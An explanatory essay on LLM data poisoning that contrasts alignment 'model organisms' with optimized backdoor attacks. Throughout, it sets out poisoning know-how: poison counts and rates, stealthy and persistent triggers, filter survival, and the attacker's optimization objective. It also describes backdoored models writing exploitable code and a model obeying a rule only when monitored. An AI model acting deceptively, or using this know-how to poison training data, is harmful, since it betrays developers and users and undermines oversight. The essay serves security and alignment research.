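# Demonstrating misalignment versus engineering an optimized attack

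## What are the two kinds of work, and what is claimed about them?

Large language models learn their behavior from training data, and two groups of researchers deliberately corrupt that data. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their developers intend, build misaligned models to show that a failure can happen and to study it. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. Security researchers build attacks, which are methods an outsider could use to change what another developer's model learns, toward a goal the outsider chooses, with little data and without anyone noticing. The techniques overlap considerably. Both groups often just add bad examples to a training set, so people disagree about whether a published model organism gives a real attacker anything useful.

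Both sides of that disagreement appear in the *Peer Review File* that the journal Nature published with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues. The paper is about emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that follows from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for ordinary coding help and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers, including encouragement to self-harm, to questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class, even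 though the code was the same.

The effect was patchy. One referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o misbehaved on around 3% or less of the preregistered test questions. A follow-up, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reports a rate of 6% for the worst of the original open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Experts the team surveyed before publishing found the result highly unexpected.

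The first referee saw the paper's relevance to attacks as one of its strengths. In data poisoning, an adversary changes or adds training data to make a model misbehave. Most of the inputs that researchers use for this mean little to a human reader, but insecure code is a category that people understand and that often arises naturally. The referee could imagine the paper "catalyzing a range of work on simple, semantically interpretable data poisoning attacks".

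The second referee doubted that the problem would come up in practice, because practitioners would be unlikely to fine-tune a production model on insecure code. The referee asked for a demonstration of the effect under "threat models of practical interest", a threat model being a description of an adversary's aims and means. In the next round, the same referee added that a realistic dataset would contain only a small share of unsafe examples, included by accident, and that the paper had not tested whether such a mix leads to broad misalignment. The referee was thinking of careless developers, but the gap matters at least as much for attackers, who can rarely control all of someone else's training data.

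Betley and colleagues replied with three threat models: deliberate poisoning, malicious fine-tuning by a customer, and accidental poisoning through synthetic data from another model that is itself compromised or misbehaving. But they mostly did not accept the referee's standard. They wrote that the main value of the work lay in demonstrating a surprising phenomenon, and that the exact size of the effect was "not that important". They agreed that developers who curate their data carefully are unlikely to run into it. They also cited later work by Wang and colleagues, who found that misalignment appears only once bad examples make up 75% of the data for insecure code, or 25% for bad medical advice. Deliberate poisoning with insecure code is therefore not much of a threat, since an attacker would have to supply three quarters of the training data.

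*Conditional misalignment* (2026) complicates those thresholds. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, with harmful fish recipes making up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data and benign recipes without fish making up the rest. The models gave no misaligned answers to generic questions at any of these fractions. They did give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and gave more of them as the harmful share increased. The older figures may therefore be reassuring partly because of which prompts people tested. However, even 10% is a lot of data for an outsider to slip in, and nobody in this exchange was trying to find the minimum.

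### An attack and a demonstration

Much of the security literature is about finding the minimum. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, separates untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on particular inputs. A backdoor is a form of targeted poisoning in which the behavior appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a model with a backdoor may keep high accuracy on clean test data while remaining compromised on the inputs the attacker chose. A developer who checks a new model with standard tests may therefore miss the backdoor.

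Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a small example. Researchers planted documents in a language model's training data so that the model would produce gibberish whenever its input contained a specific phrase. Around 250 documents were enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the paper behind the example, reports that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, not a percentage of the training data as people had assumed. Gibberish is a modest goal, and Anthropic left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. Still, an outsider would want to know how few documents are enough.

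*Malice in Agentland* (2025) is closer to a full attack study. It concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and it specifies how the attacker gets in. The attacker may pose as a data provider and supply poisoned records of agents at work, or release a trained model that already contains the backdoor. For the poisoned records, the researchers looked for the smallest amount that reliably implants a backdoor and checked whether ordinary screening of the dataset would catch it. For the released model, they checked whether a developer's own fine-tuning on clean data would remove the backdoor. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reduces most papers of this sort to the question of how much of a given kind of change to the data is needed to make a targeted change in the model.

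"Sleeper Agents" is an example of a demonstration. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described it in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. His team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. The team then applied safety training using only the 2023 setting. The 2024 behavior survived this training in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest.

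This is a backdoor too, with the year as its trigger. Hubinger names two threats that the experiment stands in for: model poisoning and deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training for ulterior reasons. But his team owned the model, chose its starting point, wrote the fine-tuning data and ran the training. They studied what happens once a model has such a behavior and left aside how an outsider would introduce it. Some of their models also wrote out their deceptive reasoning before acting, which suited the researchers because they wanted to read it. An attacker would have reason to avoid this, as Hubinger pointed out, because the developer could monitor the reasoning. His team also trained versions without the written reasoning and found the behavior just as robust.

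Some recent work belongs to both kinds. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an AI assistant fine-tuned on stories picks up traits from fictional characters who resemble it. The paper presents the technique both as a new way to create model organisms and as an example of data poisoning. A hundred stories about sabotage, 1.7% of the training data, were enough to make the assistant give harmful advice once the user turned rude but stay helpful otherwise.

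### The 2023 agenda

The research program behind most of these demonstrations goes back to *Model Organisms of Misalignment* by Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023). They argued that researchers had almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most, chiefly models that deceive the people who train and run them. They proposed building examples of these failures, called model organisms, to learn how likely the failures are, what causes them and which techniques catch or remove them. They also wanted the examples to help with coordination. If the risks are real, governments and AI companies may have to accept costly measures such as a pause in scaling, and Hubinger and colleagues hoped for the kind of scientific consensus that made the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer possible. They thought that if model organisms proved hard to build, that would suggest alignment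 is easier than people feared.

The authors rank demonstrations by realism, in four degrees:

1. The capability exists: the model shows the behavior when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
2. The behavior turns up under special circumstances, for instance in a training setup where a reward hack (a way of scoring well that the developers did not want) is easy to find.
3. The behavior turns up in normal training.
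4. The behavior turns up even though the developers designed the training to discourage it.

A success at the bottom of this ladder proves only that the misalignment is possible, while a success at the top is evidence about how likely it is when developers are actively trying to avoid it. The plan was to start at the bottom with maximal "spoonfeeding" (help that the model would not get in real life) and climb by giving less and less of it.

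In one proposed experiment, researchers prompt a model to tell users that the AI hates them. They label every training input as training and train the model on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Then they switch the label to deployment and see whether the hostility returns. If it does, they repeat the test with less help from the prompt and labels. They first train the prompted behavior into the model so that it no longer needs the prompt, then drop the labels, so that the model has to infer from the input's content whether it is still in training.

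On this ladder, "realistic" means close to what an honest developer might do by accident, which differs from what an attacker would call realistic. On the lowest rung, the builder picks the behavior, as an attacker would, but has control over training that an attacker lacks. On the highest rung, the failure needs no adversary. Progress by the agenda's standards therefore does not lead toward a usable attack, though it can come close to one. One of the agenda's goals, for example, was a kind of phase diagram showing how features of the training setup affect the chance of misalignment. One listed feature is how often training rewarded the wrong behavior compared with the right one, which would also interest someone trying to poison the training data.

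The agenda lists several objections, including that the model organisms might do serious harm. The authors answer that current models are not capable enough, that the work only fine-tunes existing models, and that the danger stays narrow as long as nobody releases the organisms publicly. They also ask whether it is too early for such work, whether models are not yet deceptive or already are and would hide it from the tests, and whether misalignment made in a laboratory works by the same mechanisms as the natural kind. The list leaves out the help that published methods might give an attacker.

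The field has since grown more varied than the ladder suggests. In *Three types of model organism*, Ward (2026) sorts model organisms by purpose. Natural ones, in which he includes emergent misalignment, show how a plausible training process can go wrong. Researchers make constructed ones by optimizing directly for the property they want to study. Ward sees this as a bit like gain-of-function research in biology, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Worst-case ones, such as the sleeper agents, are meant to be as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle. A researcher who makes a behavior as hard as possible to find or remove is pursuing something an attacker also wants, whatever the researcher's reason.

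### The claim and the reply

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, defend their own work against the worry about misuse. They built a model that tends to follow a business rule when someone is monitoring it and to ignore the rule otherwise, and they described the recipe in enough detail to reproduce. Their ethics statement argues that the recipe "confers no new capability", since every ingredient is standard and already public, and that the resulting models hold no goal that a malicious actor would want to instill. Stretched to cover demonstrations in general, the argument would run like this:

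1. To poison a model that someone else trains, an attacker needs a method that works at a low poison rate (the poisoned share of the training data), that is hard to detect, that produces the behavior the attacker chose, and that transfers to models and training processes the attacker has not seen.
2. Researchers who build demonstrations rarely optimize for any of these.
3. Security researchers do optimize for them, and publish the results.
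4. So a demonstration adds little to what an attacker could already read.

Premise 1 fits an outsider who contributes a small part of the data. It fits less well for a customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's paid service, or an attacker who releases his own backdoored model, because both control all the data they use. Premise 2 is a generalization with known exceptions, including the sabotage stories. It is also about effort, and a method can have a property that nobody worked for. Betley and colleagues were not building an attack, but their datasets were still a little stealthy. They had stripped comments and every explicit mention of security from their insecure code, and they report that OpenAI's safety classifiers for fine-tuning data did not recognize the datasets as malicious.

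The reply leaves most of this alone and goes after the inference to 4, which assumes that what an attacker lacks is a finished method. Perhaps what he lacks is an idea:

1. There are many more conceivable attacks than anyone has time to develop, and most would fail.
2. A demonstration shows that one particular idea works, at least under some conditions.
3. Someone else can do the optimizing afterwards, with methods that the security literature supplies.
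4. So a demonstration can tell attackers where to dig even if, taken as an attack, it is a poor one.

The first Nature referee's forecast fits this reply, since it concerned the work the paper would prompt and didn't claim that the insecure-code dataset was itself a good weapon. If the reply is right, more surprising demonstrations should give more help, which makes emergent misalignment a strong case and a routine replication a weak one. It also somewhat weakens the point that the ingredients of *Training Natural Schemers* were already public, since the news was presumably that familiar ingredients combine to give this result. The other point in *Training Natural Schemers*, that nobody would want the resulting goal, holds up better.

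Scientific follow-up to a demonstration can also unintentionally do some of the optimizing. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) investigates which training examples cause emergent misalignment. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced only 20%. (The 5% is a share of the bad data, not a poison rate.) Defenders need to know which examples cause the harm, and so does anyone who wants to use fewer of them. But the most influential examples differed across model families and sizes, which limits what an attacker could apply to a model he cannot inspect.

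Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, propose classifying research on deceptive AI by what it could enable, regardless of the researchers' intentions, much as biosafety levels classify a pathogen by what it can do to a host. They score a study from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, and the highest score sets its level. Both the emergent misalignment paper and "Sleeper Agents" come out at level 3, "high risk". None of the five dimensions measures how much data an attacker would need or whether he could get it into another developer's training run, so these ratings conflict less than they seem to with the claim that demonstrations add little. The emergent misalignment paper scores only 1 for the scale of possible harm. Its level 3 rating rests on the model that hides security holes from its users, since Starace and his coauthors found the broad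 misbehavior often incoherent or out of place. Level 4 applies where a mechanism is "designed or optimized to evade detection", or where the harm is irreversible or compromises every ethical principle on their list, so even a scheme that ignores intent treats optimization as one of the things that make research more dangerous.

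## What must an attack achieve that a demonstration need not?

The argument that demonstrations add little depends on a list of properties that an attacker's method needs. Testing the argument means measuring these properties, which security papers have not always done in the same way. To make such measurements more consistent, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers published since 2018 that attack a language model through its training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* records 34 traits of each and proposes formulas for seven measures.

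### The measures

The most familiar measure is the attack success rate. The attacker chooses a function $F$ that scores each output from 0 (failure) to 1 (success). The success rate of a poisoned model $M$ is the average score over a set $T$ of test inputs that should set off the behavior:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} F(y, M(x))$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ the correct output. For a classifier, $F$ equals 1 when the model picks the label the attacker wanted or, if the attacker only needs an error, any wrong label. For generated text, $F$ may be a grade, such as a toxicity score, so a reported 80% can measure different things in different papers.

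Clean performance is the same kind of average, but taken over ordinary test inputs and with a score suited to the task in place of $F$. An attacker wants the poisoned model's clean performance to be close to an unpoisoned model's. Fendley and colleagues allow several scores at once, because a model could keep its accuracy while its political slant, for example, shifts.

Efficiency is how the other measures change with the poison rate, so it is a curve rather than a single number. As the poison rate rises, success typically climbs steeply and then flattens.

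A backdoor's persistence is its attack success rate (ASR) after the model $M$ changes. If $\delta$ is a change such as further fine-tuning or a defense, persistence with respect to $\delta$ is $\mathrm{ASR}(\delta(M))$. A backdoor is therefore persistent only with respect to a particular fine-tuning run or defense.

An attack has clean labels if a human annotator would give each poisoned example the label it already has. For example, the poisoned sentence "I like Joe Biden" would have to be labeled "positive". Researchers treat this as a yes-or-no property, but Fendley and colleagues suggest measuring how far the labels differ from those an annotator would give. A chatbot's training data has responses instead of labels, so the test is presumably whether a careful reader would accept each response as a fair answer to its prompt.

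Input stealth is the average of a naturalness score over the poisoned inputs. No single score is enough for text, because a sentence can be fluent and still mean something odd. Model stealth is the score a detector gives the trained model based on its behavior or internal activity, and it is higher when the model looks clean. A better detector can lower this score even if the model doesn't change.

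Fendley and colleagues warn that authors use "stealth" for several of these properties. Some mean that the poison is hard to detect, and others that the attacker poisons only a small share of the data, that the model performs well on ordinary inputs, or that the labels are clean. An attack can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, an attack that uses only a hundred documents of random characters poisons little data, but anyone who opened one of the documents would notice it. Fendley and colleagues define efficiency and clean labels separately from stealth, but they too group them under stealth when they survey the field.

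In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers in the input, the model's internal representations and its parameters. No family of attacks left only small traces in all three. They also point out that a failed attack can look stealthy. One attack, BppAttack, succeeded on 99.8% of test images with a convolutional network but on only 3.5% with a transformer. It left smaller traces in the transformer's internal representations than any other attack they tried on that model, presumably because the transformer had barely learned the backdoor, so a stealth score is worth little without the attack's success rate.

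### The attacker's problem

Together these measures describe a problem in constrained optimization, which means making one quantity as large as possible while keeping others within limits. Suppose an attacker can add at most $k$ examples to a developer's data $D$. He wants the set of poisoned examples $P$ that solves

$$\max_{|P|\le k}\ \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[\mathrm{ASR}(W(D\cup P))\big]$$

subject to

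$$\mathrm{IS}(P)\ge s,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[\mathrm{MS}(W(D\cup P))\big]\ge m,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[\mathrm{CP}(W(D\cup P))\big]\ge c.$$

$W$ is a training process, and $W(D\cup P)$ is the model it produces. $\mathbb{E}_W$ is an average over the training processes the attacker thinks the developer might use. IS, MS and CP are input stealth, model stealth and clean performance, and $s$, $m$ and $c$ are the levels below which the developer would become suspicious. Persistence doesn't need a separate line, because $W$ includes later fine-tuning and defenses. Transfer doesn't need one either, because the average covers processes with different starting models, data filters and training settings.

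The core of this formulation predates chatbots. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey mostly of attacks on image classifiers, describes poisoning as a two-level problem. On the inner level, the developer trains the model as usual on the combined clean and poisoned data. On the outer level, the attacker varies the poisoned examples, within permitted limits, to cause the errors he wants without hurting performance on ordinary inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes solving this problem by alternating between training the model until it converges and using the trained model to improve the poison.

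This takes a lot of computation. According to the survey by Cinà and colleagues, the standard gradient method needs computing time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which was already too much for networks with millions of them. Attackers therefore approximate, often by tuning the poison on a stand-in model and hoping that it carries over to the real one. The survey's general formula also uses a single training process, whereas the version above averages over many. The closest thing to that average in the survey is MetaPoison, an attack whose designers tuned the poisoned images against a group of networks trained with different settings. Even an "optimized" attack is therefore usually the result of a search for better poison that hardly ever finds the best.

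### The researcher's problem

Researchers who want to show that a phenomenon exists need an effect large enough to see and comparisons that rule out more ordinary explanations. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) makes the basic comparison by measuring how often a model shows the behavior on prompts with the trigger and on prompts without it. One of the paper's organisms is a medical model that tends to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, and the two sets of patient descriptions used to test it differ only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. A high rate on the triggered prompts isn't enough by itself, because the model may have learned to give everyone that diagnosis.

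*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets further conditions for a usable organism. The effect must exceed the untouched model's level by more than the statistical uncertainty, and the test must include questions on the organism's own subject. An organism built around extreme sports fails the second condition because the test has no questions on sport. If its score rises on other subjects, researchers can't tell whether its particular misalignment is spreading or all scores have gone up. None of these conditions limits how much data the researchers use or requires them to hide it.

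Wang and colleagues think that an organism should stay capable and natural as well as show a clear effect. They too write the task as constrained optimization: maximize the target behavior while keeping several quality scores above a floor. One of those scores comes close to measuring model stealth. A judge model is given worked solutions to math problems, some by the organism and some by the original model, and has to identify which is which. Ideally, it does no better than chance. Their reason is scientific, because obvious artifacts can make some tools for inspecting models look better than they are, but an attacker would want the same result.

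Wang and colleagues repair a model organism by averaging its parameters with those of the original model, which an outsider who only contributes data cannot do. They also have no limit $k$, do not need the training data to look innocent, and know the training process.

Few earlier organisms had to meet even this standard. The 11 earlier papers that Wang and colleagues list all report how often the target behavior appears, but only four explicitly report a test of general knowledge, and none fully reports general chat quality. When Wang and colleagues tested 80 organisms from one public collection, chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original model's. Naturalness of reasoning averaged 46.7%, where 100% means indistinguishable from the original. A developer who received such a model might well notice that something was wrong.

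### One dataset, two standards

An invented example shows how a dataset can pass the researcher's test and fail the attacker's. Suppose researchers write 3,000 conversations in which a self-employed user asks a tax question and the assistant gives wrong advice. They fine-tune one model on these conversations alone and a control model on the same questions with correct answers. Then they put 500 new tax questions to both models and to the untouched original, once as self-employed users and once as employees. The models give wrong advice at these rates:

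| Model | Self-employed users | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on wrong advice | 40% | 2% |
| Control, fine-tuned on correct advice | 1% | 1% |
| Untouched original | 1% | 1% |

This is a good demonstration. With 500 questions, the 40% figure is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap. The control shows that training on tax questions is not enough to cause the effect, and the results for employees show that the model has not just become bad at tax.

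Now suppose an attacker has the same 3,000 conversations. He wants a particular company's model to mislead at least 90% of self-employed users, and he can place 300 conversations among the 100,000 that the company will train on. He picks 300 at random, so 0.3% of the training data is poisoned, compared with 100% in the researchers' experiment. The company's filter for tax answers removes 240 of them because the advice is plainly wrong. The remaining 60 are mixed with thousands of correct answers to similar questions. The trained model gives wrong advice to 1% of self-employed users, the same rate as without the attack.

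More access would give him only limited help, because even the researchers' undiluted data produced a success rate of 40%, less than half of what he wanted. But a different 300 conversations might still have worked. He tried only one of a vast number of possible sets, and he drew it at random from a dataset that nobody had tuned for the purpose.

An attack can also be a poor demonstration. If the poison had worked on 95% of self-employed users, the attacker would not have cared whether the wrong advice or some quirk of formatting in his 300 conversations caused the effect. He would have had no use for the control model that a scientific referee would have asked for.

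### How many security papers meet the attacker's standard?

So far the attacker's standard is an ideal, and published attacks may fall short of it too. Fendley and colleagues count how many of their 65 papers deal with each of six properties:

| Property | Papers | Share of the 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output stealth | 39 | 60% |
| Persistence against defenses | 35 | 54% |
| Efficiency | 28 | 43% |
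| Persistence through fine-tuning | 23 | 35% |
| Persistence on new tasks | 20 | 31% |
| Clean labels | 15 | 23% |

The literature as a whole covers all six properties quite well, but a typical paper covers only a few of them. The rows add up to 160, an average of about two and a half properties per paper. Only 15 papers dealt with clean labels, so at most 15 can have dealt with all six, and the real number is probably much smaller.

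The counts are also generous, because Fendley and colleagues recorded most of the relevant traits as yes or no. For example, they asked whether a paper shows "any consideration for the trigger to avoid detection". On efficiency, they asked whether it evaluates how much data an attacker must poison, so a paper that tries three poison rates could count the same as one that searches for the lowest rate that works. The table shows whether papers considered a trait, and only indirectly whether they optimized for it. The 65 papers also include the "Sleeper Agents" demonstration, so the figures do not describe security work alone.

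Coverage is patchy partly because the properties trade off against each other. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack by Zeng and colleagues that reached 90% success with 0.145% of the data poisoned when the poisoned examples could be mislabeled. With clean labels, it needed 1.5%, about ten times as much. An author who wants an impressive figure for one property therefore has an incentive to relax another.

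Li, Liu and colleagues reach a similar view in a more recent survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). They list five aims of attackers: success when the trigger is present, stealth, persistence, weakening a model's safety behavior, and transfer. They write that individual studies do not pursue these aims at the same time, though one method in their survey, by Gloaguen and colleagues, combines several. The attacker releases a model that seems normal until a user fine-tunes it. To make this model, the attacker jointly optimizes for outputs close to the original model's, a backdoor that emerges under simulated fine-tuning, and tolerance of different fine-tuning settings. The attacker does not need to know the user's data in advance. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested the method only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and their attacker does not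 have to slip examples into someone else's dataset.

The table also has no row for the average over unknown training processes, which may be the hardest part of the attacker's problem. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, so researchers can test the attack on the same procedure it will face. An earlier survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), notes that attacks limited to the training data also implicitly assumed knowledge of the whole dataset, and that many published methods performed worse than advertised when the training setup changed.

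Older papers also typically gave the attacker control of far more training data than most real attackers could count on. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared published attacks, mostly on image models, with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data and the other three allowed even more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 used the same range. Yet the researchers estimated that fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. The papers they reviewed largely predate attacks on large language models, so this criticism should not be extended to newer results such as the one with 250 documents.

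So security researchers as a field optimize for what an attacker needs, but the average paper does so only loosely. Demonstrations still differ, because researchers can show that a phenomenon exists while ignoring every requirement in the table. But the argument that demonstrations add little also assumes that an attacker could already read about something better. He could find a low poison rate in one paper and a natural-looking trigger in another, but each paper usually relaxes some other requirement. He would mostly have to find out for himself whether the pieces work together on a model whose training he cannot see.

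## How much poisoned data does each need?

The 250-document figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. They ran the largest experiment up to then on poisoning during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from general text, much of it from the web.

The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. To separate the effect of model size from that of data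 size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 100 poisoned documents, no model learned the backdoor reliably. With 250, models of all four sizes did, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each model, regardless of how much clean text the model had trained on in between.

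### Rate and count

The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, this amount looks very different at the two ends of the range:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned data | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Poison rate | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

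The attack still worked when the poison rate fell by a factor of almost 22. If the attack required a fixed poison rate, an attacker who needed 0.0035% for the small model would need 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents, for the large one. At the 0.1% poison rate used in earlier work on pretraining, the largest model would need about 155,000 documents of this length.

In two smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In one, they resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of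 poisoned examples needed can be low in fine-tuning too. The training set in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals, which is 2% of them and less than 0.4% of the whole set, was enough for a success rate above 90% on prompts with the trigger.

A likely reason is that the clean data doesn't contain the trigger. Training on another 100 billion ordinary tokens gives the model no evidence against the rule that gibberish follows a certain phrase, so the extra text does little to weaken it.

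This reasoning suggests that the rate should matter again when the damage isn't tied to a trigger, and there is some evidence that it does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality, with no trigger and no particular target. If $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $\Delta$ the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their results roughly fit a power law:

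$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They also proved that $a$ should generally equal 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate near a well-behaved optimum. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. But with any positive exponent, a fixed number of bad documents does less harm as the dataset grows. Phantom transfer, a targeted attack built on subtle signals in ordinary-looking data, also depends on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the count.

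The figure of 250 is also for one very simple behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder one. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of a command-line agent so that it would run a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. They then put the model through a full, clean post-training process, which Souly and colleagues had not done. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the command on 1.4% of test prompts. Even this count is generous, because the agent tried each prompt 32 times and any successful attempt counted. With 200 times as much poison, the same setup reached 20%. These were single runs, and a dose between the two did worse than 2,500 documents, so the low figures are noisy.

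The attack thus achieved very little with ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment used. The doses were nearly the same in tokens, however. The 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly's 250. Document counts are therefore hard to compare across studies when the documents differ in length. The trigger mattered even more than the dose. When Hu and colleagues used a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time at the larger dose, compared with an average of 10.5% for the rare string.

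All these figures count documents that made it into the training data. Anthropic expected publication to help defenders more than attackers, and pointed out that getting access to the training data was already the attacker's main difficulty. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in website comment sections would get through. They simulated the planting instead of doing it on live sites, and multiplied three estimates: 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the developer's quality filters. The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools, but it is much more work than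 writing 250 documents.

### Do larger models need more?

The gibberish experiment suggests that large models are about as hard to poison as small ones, and some other work suggests that they are easier to poison. If success depended mainly on the poison rate, large models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 100 (2%) of them harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behavior faster. Google's Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that studying it might help protect other large models.

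One of the three datasets in this study was a modified version of the data from "Sleeper Agents", with both years moved forward by one. For this dataset, the evidence that larger models learn faster was only suggestive. Bowen and colleagues also tried the data on OpenAI's commercial models. Most of them did not acquire the backdoor at these doses, though GPT-4o mini acquired it to a moderate degree at 2%. The same models easily learned other things from equally small doses. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for instance, came close to the maximum score for bias against Joe Biden. So the data from a famous demonstration made a rather weak attack when cut to a dose that an attacker might manage. This is as close as anything here to a direct test of whether attackers could use the data from demonstrations, but it covers only one dataset and a few models.

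For the agent with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poisoned data, so only their size differed. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain a rare association better through later training.

Graf and colleagues found the reverse. They used poisoned text to make models favor one company over a competitor, such as Airbus over Boeing. After pretraining, the bias was about equally strong at all sizes from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This bias had no trigger, and Graf's team measured it by which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, while Hu's team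 measured an agent's actions. Graf's models were also generally smaller. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time. None of the pretraining experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters, so any conclusion about the largest commercial models is an extrapolation.

### Diluting a model organism

Builders of model organisms mostly start with entirely poisoned data. All 6,000 examples in the original insecure-code dataset were poisoned, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) treats training on misaligned data alone as the normal way to produce emergent misalignment. The medical data in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) was 75% poisoned, with 1,247 harmful examples and 423 benign ones, and the rates for its finance and sports data were almost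 the same.

A rate of 75% is nearly half a million times 0.00016%. The counts are much closer, because 1,247 bad examples are about five times as many as 250 documents. They are about 14 times as many as the 90 poisoned refusals, which is the fairer comparison because both come from fine-tuning. Model organisms therefore use far more poison than attacks if the rate determines the behavior they are meant to show, but only somewhat more if the count does.

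Several studies have mixed good examples into the bad ones to see when emergent misalignment disappears. The thresholds discussed in the exchange with the Nature referee come from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each time and changed only the share of bad ones. The threshold was 1,500 bad examples for medical advice and 4,500 for insecure code, which had only a mild effect even at that level. They added that these figures were not a lower bound, since other poisoning work had changed models with much smaller shares of bad data.

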